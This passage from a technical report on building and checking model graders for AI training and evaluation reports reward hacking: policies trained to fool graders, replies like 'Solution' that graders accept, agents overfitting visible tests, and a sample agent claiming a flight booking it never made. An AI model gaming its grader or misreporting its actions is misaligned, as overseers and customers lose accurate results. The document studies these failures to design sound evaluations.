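When no reference exists, the grader can produce one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this on grade-school mathematics, using small models that had little room to reason and got about 20% of the problems right. Without the solutions, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers. Larger models and models from other companies accepted 48% to 76% of those same answers.

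Zhou then trained the policy to produce answers the grader would accept, which raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 89% on a sample of 128 problems. Telling the grader to recompute each problem and reject the answer if unsure lowered this share only to 72%. Making the grader write down its own answer before using the policy's answer lowered the share to 1.2%, even though the grader could see both answers.

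The reason is that a grader that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If it solves a fraction *a* of the problems, it can accept at most 1 − *a* of the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved 93%, so the limit was 7%. The limit doesn't hold if the policy's answer influences the grader's, and it offers little protection if the grader is bad at the task. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match.

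Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for this defence in the default grader settings of eight popular testing frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations used it. Nine had the grader work through the problem with the answer already in view, an approach that barely helped in Zhou's tests. All nine contain the same typo, which shows that they come from one prompt.

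Gozel also tested the defence on short Python programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run, and a search kept the ones that scored best on a few visible tests and a grader running on Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the candidates scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged intervals that didn't touch, and the grader quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the grader had to solve the task first, no candidate that failed the hidden tests scored highly.

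On another task, reading durations written as text, the defence increased the number of wrong programs with high scores, from 37 to 50 in one comparison and from 41 to 75 in the other. The grader's own solution was wrong, so the search favoured programs that made the same mistake.

Having a grader solve the tasks first, and checking its solutions, would have predicted both results for a few pence. This check also showed that a cheaper model can be the better grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and Opus 4.8 in only one, and under the ordinary settings Haiku gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs.

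This evidence comes from four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect. Gozel reports all four but explains that a rule Gozel had set for admitting tasks would have excluded them. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them, but has published the candidates' results and the hidden tests for others to check.

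### Order, length and tone

Early studies of model graders found that they preferred the first answer and the longer answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests in October 2026. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

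Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two older graders. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, but all five newer graders penalised it, sometimes rejecting the better answer because it was padded. Correcting a newer grader for favouring long answers could therefore make it worse.

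Tone and citations still affect graders as much as before. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or adding a made-up citation to it, often made the graders choose the other answer. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A typical one cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a typical 2026 language-model grader, but all eight were sensitive to order. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes that bias but doubles the cost. On 19 to 24% of prompts in the tests of order, tone, citations and claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. A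 test that counts only verdicts would miss those shifts, but a policy trained with the probability as its reward would be trained on them.

### A preference for its own answers

A grader may also favour text written by the same model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, and the mean difference was 1.22 places. The preference appeared with and without a rubric. In simulated consultations with patients, it was about half a place.

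*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias in rubric grading, where it grew with output length on medical and coding tasks. The bias was stronger when the grader recognised the output as its own.

Not every study finds this bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared graders' scores with human scores for the same answers and found no significant preference for any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern either. The methods may explain some of the difference. Ansari and colleagues compared each model with other models, not with people, so a model that correctly recognized a strength in its own answer would also look biased. But it is unlikely that each of the eight models was right about its own answers and the others were wrong.

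This bias matters most when a team compares models from different companies or trains a policy with a grader built on the same model. NVIDIA's tutorial uses GPT-4o mini in both roles for convenience, but its configuration allows a separate grader.

### Credit for empty replies

A grader can make errors even when it has a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these replies as correct even though it had the correct answers.

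The researchers then gave ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of graders on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted them. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
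| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's worst result was for a blank space on high-school mathematics. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts helped on some question sets and hurt on others. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

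To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the grader. They took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set to produce Master-RM-7B, which did no worse than before at ordinary grading. Multi-sub RM started from the same model but used only the ordinary examples. It averaged 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from training the model to grade at all, while the fragments mainly reduced the worst cases.

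These graders date from 2025 or earlier, and the ten replies were fixed, whereas a policy in training can keep finding new ones. Some protections don't require retraining the grader. NVIDIA's code scores an empty reply 0 without calling the grader, although a colon would get past that check. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, sends its graders three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. Before a training run, a team could test its own grader with the same kinds of controls, plus a blank space and the word "Solution".

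## What a suite for common applications would contain

Most applications need several graders because each one covers only part of what can go wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company Descript tests a video-editing agent. Descript checks that the agent didn't break anything, did what the user asked, and did it well. An edit can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

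The table gives a suite for each of seven kinds of application. The last column shows whether a team can use the graders for training, for testing or for both.

| Application | Failures that matter | Graders | Data they need | Gates | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields and classifying | Wrong or invented values, missed rare labels | Schema check, field comparison, label match | Reference record or label | Schema, fields that trigger an action | Both |
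| Answering from documents | Unsupported claims, missing facts, answers the documents don't contain | Retrieval check, grounding grader, fact coverage | Retrieved text, required facts | Grounding | Both, if grounding and coverage stay together |
| Service agents with tools | Forbidden or missing actions, false statements about them | State check, policy check, grounding grader, tone grader | Final state, policy document, tool log, transcript | State and policy | Both for the gates, mainly testing for tone |
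| Writing code | Broken features, security flaws, shortcuts | Visible and hidden tests, static analysis, quality rubric | Repository, working environment, tests | Tests pass, test files unchanged | Visible tests for training, hidden tests for testing |
| Summarising and free writing | Invented claims, omitted points, poor style | Grounding grader, point coverage, word count, pairwise comparison | Source text, key points, style guide | Grounding, where there is a source | Both, except style comparisons |
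| Expert advice | Dangerous advice, missed emergencies | A rubric for each case | Expert-written criteria | Dangerous advice | Testing, with separate cases for training |
| Sensitive requests | Harmful help, needless refusals | Harm grader, refusal grader | Content rules, a label for each prompt | Harmful help | Both, but only as a pair |

### Answers that code can largely check

Extraction and classification are the easiest applications to grade, because each item has one right answer and code can compare it with the reply. The team can use the same graders for training and testing if it keeps separate items for each. Choosing the items is harder. Suppose 90 of the help desk's 100 test tickets are about hardware, five are about software and five belong under Other. A model that always answers "Hardware" scores 0.90. If the team instead averages the accuracy for each of the three labels,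 the same model scores 0.33. OpenAI warns that a skewed training set can lead the model to guess the common label, and advises developers to balance the set or give rare cases more weight.

Empty fields cause a similar problem. If every invoice in a test set shows a purchase order number, a model that invents the number when it is missing will never lose points for doing so. The set therefore needs some invoices without one, each with an empty value as its reference answer. Which fields should be gates depends on how the application uses the record. If it pays invoices automatically, a record with the wrong total should fail even if every other field is right.

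An assistant that answers questions from documents can fail in its search or in its reply. Code can check the search by testing whether the results include the passage that contains the answer. A grounding grader, usually a language model, then compares the reply with the retrieved text. The one in Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* labels each sentence of the reply and returns 0 if the retrieved text contradicts or fails to support any of them, so it works as a gate. A plain average would give 0.9 to a reply with nine supported sentences and one that invents a refund term.

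A grounding grader doesn't check whether the documents are right. If the search returns an old refund policy that allows 60 days, a reply that repeats the figure passes. To catch this, the team needs someone who knows the current terms to list the facts a good answer must contain. Grounding is also a poor reward by itself, because a reply like "Please contact the shop" makes no unsupported claim and so passes without answering the question. Training also has to reward replies for including the required facts.

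The items should include some questions that the documents can't answer, where the correct response is to decline. When Anthropic's developers tested web search in Claude, they similarly included both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If they had tested only the first kind, they might have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

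For code, the main graders are the project's own tests. A repair passes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects, only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. Anthropic's example of a fuller suite grades a fix to a login system that accepts an empty password. Unit tests try an empty and a missing password, and static analysis tools inspect the program for errors and security flaws without running it. A state check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log, and a model grader uses a rubric to judge the quality of the code. Anthropic says teams typically rely on the unit tests and the quality rubric, and add the other graders only when they need them.

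An agent can optimise for any test it sees, as SpecBench showed, so a team should train on visible tests and keep hidden tests that combine features for testing only. The tests also have to be fair. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical jobs for agents, required a script without specifying where to save it, even though it had to be in a particular place to pass. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Rigid grading penalised 96.12 when the expected value was 96.124991…, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive agent program. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader.

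### Writing, expert advice and sensitive requests

Kumar and colleagues found that a grader of summaries needs the source text, not a reference summary. A good test item therefore consists of the article and a short list of points that any summary must include. Grounding and coverage graders can then be used for both training and testing, because invented claims and missing points are fairly definite faults. Code can check the summary's length by counting words.

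Style is harder to grade, because two competent editors may disagree about it. A pairwise comparison is useful in testing, but using it as a reward would teach the model the grader's taste as well as good writing. For writing that isn't based on a source, such as a marketing email, that leaves little to train on beyond length, format and a list of forbidden claims.

Grading advice in medicine, law or finance requires criteria that an expert has written for the particular case. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a good example for such a suite to follow. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria for judging the next reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria, 48,562 in total. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something the reply should do, and as low as −10 if it describes something the reply shouldn't do. A model grader decides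 which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the highest total possible.

Suppose someone writes that their father's face has begun to droop on one side and his speech is slurred. A physician might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance at once, 5 for asking when the symptoms began, 3 for explaining how to keep him safe in the meantime, and −8 for suggesting aspirin, which can make some strokes worse. A reply that does all four gets (10 + 5 + 3 − 8)/18 = 0.56. A reply that says only "Call an ambulance now" gets 10/18, also 0.56. The penalty only lowers the dangerous reply's score to that of the short, safe one. A medical application should therefore make dangerous advice like this a gate, so that any reply containing it fails.

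A team can copy HealthBench's design, but it needs its own cases. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, would need criteria about prescriptions and local rules on what it may sell. Writing the cases mainly takes experts' time. Anthropic names law, finance and healthcare as fields where careful human grading requires specialists. The team should reserve this suite for testing. If it also wants to train on rubrics, the experts should write separate cases for that, because a model can learn the criteria of any case it trains on.

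On sensitive subjects, an assistant may help with something harmful or refuse something harmless. NVIDIA's grader for needless refusals uses only safe prompts, so a model that complied with every request would get full reward. A grader for harmful help would likewise give full marks to a model that refused everything. Training and testing therefore both need safe and harmful prompts. On equal numbers of each, both models would average 0.5, so a test should report harmful help and needless refusals separately. Each prompt also needs a label showing whether the application should answer it, and these labels differ between applications. A question about the lethal dose of a drug may be routine in a service for pharmacists but alarming in a homework helper for children.

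### A refund agent from start to finish

Suppose a shop's agent can look up orders, read the refund policy, verify a customer's identity and issue refunds. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the agent must match the customer's email address to the order before issuing a refund. A customer who bought a £40 kettle 12 days ago asks for a refund. The correct result is one refund of £40 and a closed ticket.

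In one conversation, the agent checks the email address, looks up the order and the policy, issues the refund and writes only "£40 refunded. Allow five working days." In another, the agent apologises for the faulty kettle, explains the 30-day rule, issues the refund, says when the money will arrive and wishes the customer a good weekend. But it never checks the email address, so anyone with the order number could have got the same refund.

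The suite has four graders. A state check compares the refund and ticket records with the correct result. A policy gate, which enforces the shop's rules, is a few lines of code that read the log of tool calls:

```python
def policy_gate(tool_log, order):
    verified = False
    for call in tool_log:
        if call["tool"] == "verify_identity" and call["result"] == "match":
            verified = True
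        if call["tool"] == "process_refund":
            if not verified or order["days_since_purchase"] > 30:
                return 0
    return 1
```

A grounding grader compares the agent's statements with the policy text and the tool results. A tone grader gives the agent a quarter of a point each for acknowledging the problem, explaining the decision, saying what would happen next and closing politely.

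| Grader | What it reads | Curt agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Refund and ticket records | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gate | Tool log and order record | 1 | 0 |
| Grounding grader | Replies, policy text, tool results | 1 | 1 |
| Tone grader | Replies | 0.25 | 1 |

Without the policy check, the warm agent would score 1.00 and the curt agent 0.75. If the check were averaged in as one of four grades, the curt agent would score 0.81 and the warm agent 0.75, and both would clear a pass mark of 0.7. The warm agent scores 0 only when the check is a gate, so that failing it overrides the other grades. The team then knows that the curt agent is safe to improve and that its problem is tone.

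The state check has to be a gate too, because it catches two errors that the policy gate misses. The policy gate returns 1 if the agent does nothing, and it would allow two refunds for the same kettle. Neither check requires a fixed sequence of steps, so an agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order. Anthropic warns against grading the exact path, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect.

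Now suppose the customer bought the kettle 47 days ago. The agent should refuse a refund, so the expected state has to change. Anthropic's example of a refund task expects a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and that check would fail an agent that correctly declined the late request. Each test item should therefore include its own expected state instead of relying on one built into the grader. The set also needs both recent and late purchases, because an agent that refunded everyone would score perfectly on recent purchases alone.

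GinaLee suggests other useful cases for a refund agent, such as a customer who has lost the receipt and has no order number, and one who threatens to sue. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and running each task several times. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), and the second figure better indicates how reliable it will seem to customers.

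People still need to read the attempts that graders mark as failures. In one flight-booking task on tau2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic considers it a better solution for the customer. A business might welcome such a loophole or want to close it, and people have to make that decision because a grader can't.

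The state check and the policy gate suit both testing and training because they use records of what the agent did, which its wording can't change. The grounding and tone graders are language models that assess the agent's own text, so they are safer to use in testing than in training. In training, their scores should count only after the agent has passed the gates, and tone should carry little weight.

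Gates are compatible with Anthropic's advice to give partial credit if the team separates unfinished work from forbidden actions. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately. An agent that issues the refund without checking the customer's identity should get no credit. A state check used in training would then give partial credit for an incomplete result and act as a gate only against a wrong one, such as a double refund.

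### What existing collections include

Teams can use ready-made versions of some of these graders. Foundry, Promptfoo and NeMo Gym include many, as does *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, which has more than 200 prepared evaluations. Anthropic's guide contains designs for coding, conversational, research and computer-use agents, but not a library of graders.

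Existing graders cover short answers and structured data best. Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* lists string matches, checks against a JSON schema, and a check on database queries that can limit them to approved tables and columns. The scorers in the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* handle multiple-choice answers, numbers, and mathematical expressions that look different but have the same value. The user still has to decide which fields matter and how closely each must match.

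Foundry has the fullest set of graders for answers drawn from documents. Microsoft recommends combining its graders for retrieval, groundedness, relevance and content safety, and has another for completeness in preview. But Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* advises against using the groundedness grader on conversations where the agent called Azure AI Search, SharePoint or web search. Agents commonly find documents in these ways, so many teams will need a grounding grader from elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* includes graders for whether the retrieved text supports the reply and whether that text contains an expected fact. By default, both pass at a score of 0.5, which is low for a check that should be a gate.

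Many graders for service agents evaluate the conversation, but few check the outcome. Microsoft's Foundry has nine graders for agents, which check things like the choice of tools, their parameters and whether the agent followed its instructions, but none inspects the application's database. In a sample conversation from Microsoft's documentation, a customer asks for a flight to Paris. The agent calls a search tool and then reports that it has booked flight AF123, although the log contains no call to a booking tool. A grader of intent could reasonably pass this reply because the agent understood the request, but only the airline's reservations would show whether the customer had a seat.

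Promptfoo can check which tools an agent called, with what arguments and in what order. It also has a looser measure that compares only tool names and returns an F1 score. If the shop expects four calls (look up the order, fetch the policy, verify identity and process the refund), the warm agent made three of them, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The agent fails at Promptfoo's default threshold of 1.0 but passes at 0.8, the value in Promptfoo's example of partial matching. A missing identity check counts the same as any other missing call.

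The UK AI Security Institute leaves Inspect's users to check the final state themselves, which they can do by writing scorers that examine the sandbox where the agent worked. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym provides more, with over 100 environments that each combine a dataset, the program that runs the agent, a verifier and the state that the agent acts on. They cover coding, tool use, instruction following, safety and other subjects. Some also have a fixed evaluation split, so the same verifier can score training and testing on separate items. But the environments contain NVIDIA's tasks, so a shop would have to build a new one for its own refund system.

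For sensitive requests, Foundry's graders cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, leaks of private data and prohibited actions. Microsoft runs these risk and safety graders on its own hosted models, so developers can't choose the grading model as they can for coherence or fluency. Foundry lists no grader for needless refusals, but NeMo Gym has one. Foundry's only grader specific to software checks for security flaws, so developers need the project's own tests to check whether the program works. For expert advice and house style, a toolkit can provide a general rubric grader, but the user has to supply the criteria.

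Default settings can also change the results. In Promptfoo, a setting that specifies the model under test also makes that model the grader unless the developer names another. If a rubric grader returns only a number, Promptfoo passes any score above zero unless the developer has set a threshold.

Toolkits also differ in how they score verdicts they can't parse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect's model grader records such an item as unscored and leaves it out of the average. Suppose a grader passes eight replies, fails one and returns an unreadable verdict for the tenth. Inspect's rule gives 8/9, or 0.89. OpenAI's rule counts the unreadable verdict as 0, which gives 0.80. NVIDIA's refusal grader counts it as 0.5, which gives 0.85.

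Grader models are also retired. Microsoft recommends gpt-5-mini for complex grading, but OpenAI plans to remove the August 2025 version from its own service on 11 December 2026, though Microsoft may keep it longer. A team that changes graders should first run the old and new ones on the same outputs, or it may mistake a score difference caused by the new grader for a change in its application.

### Generic graders and reusable parts

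Some graders are presented as suitable for any application, with names such as "relevance", "coherence" or "helpfulness". Microsoft's library for testing agents runs relevance, coherence and task adherence by default, and adds tool call accuracy when the data describe the agent's tools. The objection to generic graders is that they miss failures specific to an application. For example, the warm refund conversation is relevant and coherent, and most readers would call it helpful.

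For a refund agent, GinaLee recommends starting with task adherence, intent resolution, tool call accuracy and safety graders. Task adherence is the most likely of these to catch the missing identity check, if the agent's instructions include that rule. But it is a language model reading a transcript, and in Im's study, graders of that kind either missed forbidden changes or rejected most of the correct conversations.

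A generic grader does more damage as a training reward than as a test. The Osmosis service uses one grader class for both evaluation and training runs. Its documentation, *Building Graders*, includes a sample grader that returns 1.0 if the agent used any tool. The sample is only a demonstration, and Osmosis suggests combining it with a check of the final answer. A refund agent trained on it alone could earn full reward by looking up the order and stopping there.

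Microsoft has partly accepted the objection. In *Build 2026*, Kohlmeier (2026) announced a grader that generates weighted criteria from a description of what the agent should do, arguing that "good" means different things for a support agent and a compliance reviewer. This saves time, but if the description leaves out the identity check, the criteria probably will too, so someone who knows how the shop handles refunds has to read them.

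One argument for sharing is that much of a suite isn't specific to one application. Inspect's numeric comparison removes currency symbols and thousands separators, which is as useful for refunds as for invoices. NVIDIA publishes a set of scoring components that includes text comparison, pattern-based answer extraction, JSON schema checks, sandboxed code execution and a model judge. A grounding grader takes only a reply and a source text, so a team can move it from the refund policy to a staff handbook without rewriting it. If every team also uses the same failure labels, such as "unsupported claim", "forbidden action" and "needless refusal", a company can compare its applications and collect examples of each failure in one place.

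A calibration set, the outputs that both people and the grader have labelled, transfers less well to a new application. A new team can use it as a source of hard cases, but a grader's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. In the solar-cell study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was far more lenient towards one system than towards the rest. A team that borrows a grounding grader can keep the prompt and the code, but it should label a fresh sample of its own application's replies before trusting the scores.

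## Checking a model grader against human labels

To check a model grader, people label a sample of the application's real outputs and count how often the grader gives the same verdict. A team can use this agreement rate to judge how far to trust the grader on similar outputs. The rate doesn't show that the grader will work as a training reward, because a policy in training produces outputs that nobody has labelled.

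### The procedure

To check the grounding grader for its support assistant, the shop first writes the criterion as a specific yes-or-no question, such as "Does every statement about refunds match the current policy?" People are more likely to disagree on "Is this a good reply?" because they may weigh tone, length and accuracy differently. The shop can also add a note that settles awkward cases in advance. For example, a reply that never mentions the 30-day limit passes, because a separate grader checks for missing facts.

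The team then draws perhaps 200 replies from real conversations. Someone who knows the refund policy labels each one pass or fail without seeing the grader's verdict, because seeing it first may lead them to agree with it. A second person independently labels some of the same replies to check whether both people interpret the criterion the same way.

Next, the team splits the replies at random into a tuning part and a test part. It runs the grader on the tuning part and reads every disagreement. Some will be grader errors, which a clearer prompt may fix, but others will be labelling mistakes or caused by a vague criterion. OpenAI recommends putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the grader's prompt, and these should come from the tuning part. When the team has finished changing the prompt, it runs the grader once on the test part and reports that result.

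The tuning and test parts must be separate because choosing the highest-scoring of many prompts favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with people on 80% of replies in the long run, and scores them all on the same 50 labelled replies. If the prompts made their errors independently, the best of them would score about 90% on average. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the tuning result will still be too high. If the team changes the prompt after a disappointing test result and tests again, it is tuning on the test part and needs newly labelled replies.

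### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which the grader and the human labelers agree. This measure can be very misleading when most outputs are good. Suppose people label 90 of 100 test replies good and 10 bad. The table compares a grader that passes every reply with one that makes some mistakes but catches most of the bad replies.

| | Passes everything | Catches most bad replies |
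|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Bad replies failed, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The grader that passes everything agrees with the human labels more often, but it has no value because it does the same thing as a line of code that always returns 1.

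Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes, here 81/90 for the more useful grader. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 8/10. Reporting both shows how often the grader rejects good replies and how often it lets wrong refund terms through to customers.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if the grader and the people each kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts at random:

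κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that passes everything, pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The other grader passes 83 replies in all, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764, and κ = (0.89 − 0.764)/(1 − 0.764) = 0.53.

Macro-F1 scores each label separately and averages the results. For a given label, TP counts the outputs to which both the grader and the people gave it, FP those to which only the grader did, and FN those to which only the people did:

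F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The more useful grader has an F1 of 162/173, or 0.94, for "good" and 16/27, or 0.59, for "bad", for an average of 0.76. The average weights both labels equally, however rare one of them is. The grader that passes everything is useless but still averages 0.47, with 0.95 for "good" and 0 for "bad".

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) has a real example of high agreement with a low kappa. The researchers compared a program's verdicts on 29 health web pages with those of human coders, using several criteria. The program agreed with the coders 86% of the time on whether a page presented itself as a supplement to a doctor's advice, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages passed. Agreement on whether a page gave its sources was lower, at 79%, but kappa was higher, at 0.56.

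The researchers also checked HallOumi, a model that judges whether cited web pages support a statement, on 100 statements from Google's AI Overviews. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76% sensitivity) and failed 30 of the other 33 (91% specificity). A team couldn't tell from the overall agreement of 81% that HallOumi was too strict, and it would need both error rates to adjust a reported score for the grader's mistakes.

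Kappa depends on the mix of outputs, so comparing kappas from different test sets can be misleading. If half of the shop's replies were bad and the more useful grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and found that every grader's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its simple agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which are often the hardest.

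Norman and colleagues' results are also a reason for a team to use its own labels rather than a published ranking to choose a grader. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where each comparison has an objectively correct answer.

Ten bad replies are too few for a firm result, because a specificity of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true value between about 49% and 94%. The shop could look for more bad replies among customer complaints, although these will over-represent the errors customers notice.

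### Ranking answers and repeating verdicts

If a grader returns a score, a team can also run the ordering test that OpenAI recommends, which checks whether the scores rank several answers to one question as experts do. For the kettle question, the experts might rank first a reply that states the 30-day limit and explains how to start a return, then one that states only the limit, then one that says 60 days. The grader should score each reply above the next. A grader that follows OpenAI's sample instructions could fail this test by giving two of the replies the same score, because the instructions assign 0.5 to any answer somewhat similar to the reference.

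A grader that scored three answers at random, without ties, would get the order right one time in six, so the test needs many sets of answers. The test also checks only the order of the scores, not their values. A grader that gave the three replies 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would pass, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it would approve the reply with the wrong refund period. A team that uses the grader to pass or fail replies still needs to measure its sensitivity and specificity.

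OpenAI also tells developers to check that grading is stable and matches human preferences. A grader can easily be stable without matching them, as Im found with customer-service conversations. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict on repeated runs. But Qwen chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. Norman and colleagues ran all their graders at a temperature of zero, which reduces randomness and makes verdicts more repeatable.

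In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people, and Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Both graders are old, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They still show why a team shouldn't treat consistency across repeated runs as a substitute for human labels.

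### Checks in medicine, office work and finance

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported how often a grader agreed with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

HealthBench, the set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, has unusually many human labels for checking its grader, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against these verdicts was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on about a tenth of the cases and got 0.707, and 0.681 when they compared the physicians with each other.

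The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 did much better than that, but the check covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, and the check doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies those. When Agnoli and colleagues used the benchmark to grade AI Overviews, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind.

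Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a grader for a harder job. GDPval tests models on office work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales forecast or a legal memo. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, makes the same comparisons. Both the experts and the grader give 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's score H and the grader's score A, the agreement is

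1 − |H − A|,

averaged over the comparisons. The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. The difference of five points looks small, but tossing a coin would give 50% on this measure. The grader therefore beat chance by about 16 points and the experts by about 21.

The result also leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader couldn't grade reliably. Some needed internet access, and others needed software or audio processing that the grader lacked. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend that human experts grade GDPval and don't regard the automated grader as a full substitute.

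In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) checked a grader in three steps that a small team could copy. They were studying how much financial skill language models lose when developers compress them to cut running costs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the models' answers to numerical questions and had to accept 0.146 and 14.6% as the same answer.

The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 5 grade 3,000 of the answers without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. The two graders agreed on 91.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers the graders disagreed on and 252 they agreed on, using written rules and without seeing either verdict. After weighting for how common the two groups were, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83, and Claude 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the person, and Claude more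 lenient.

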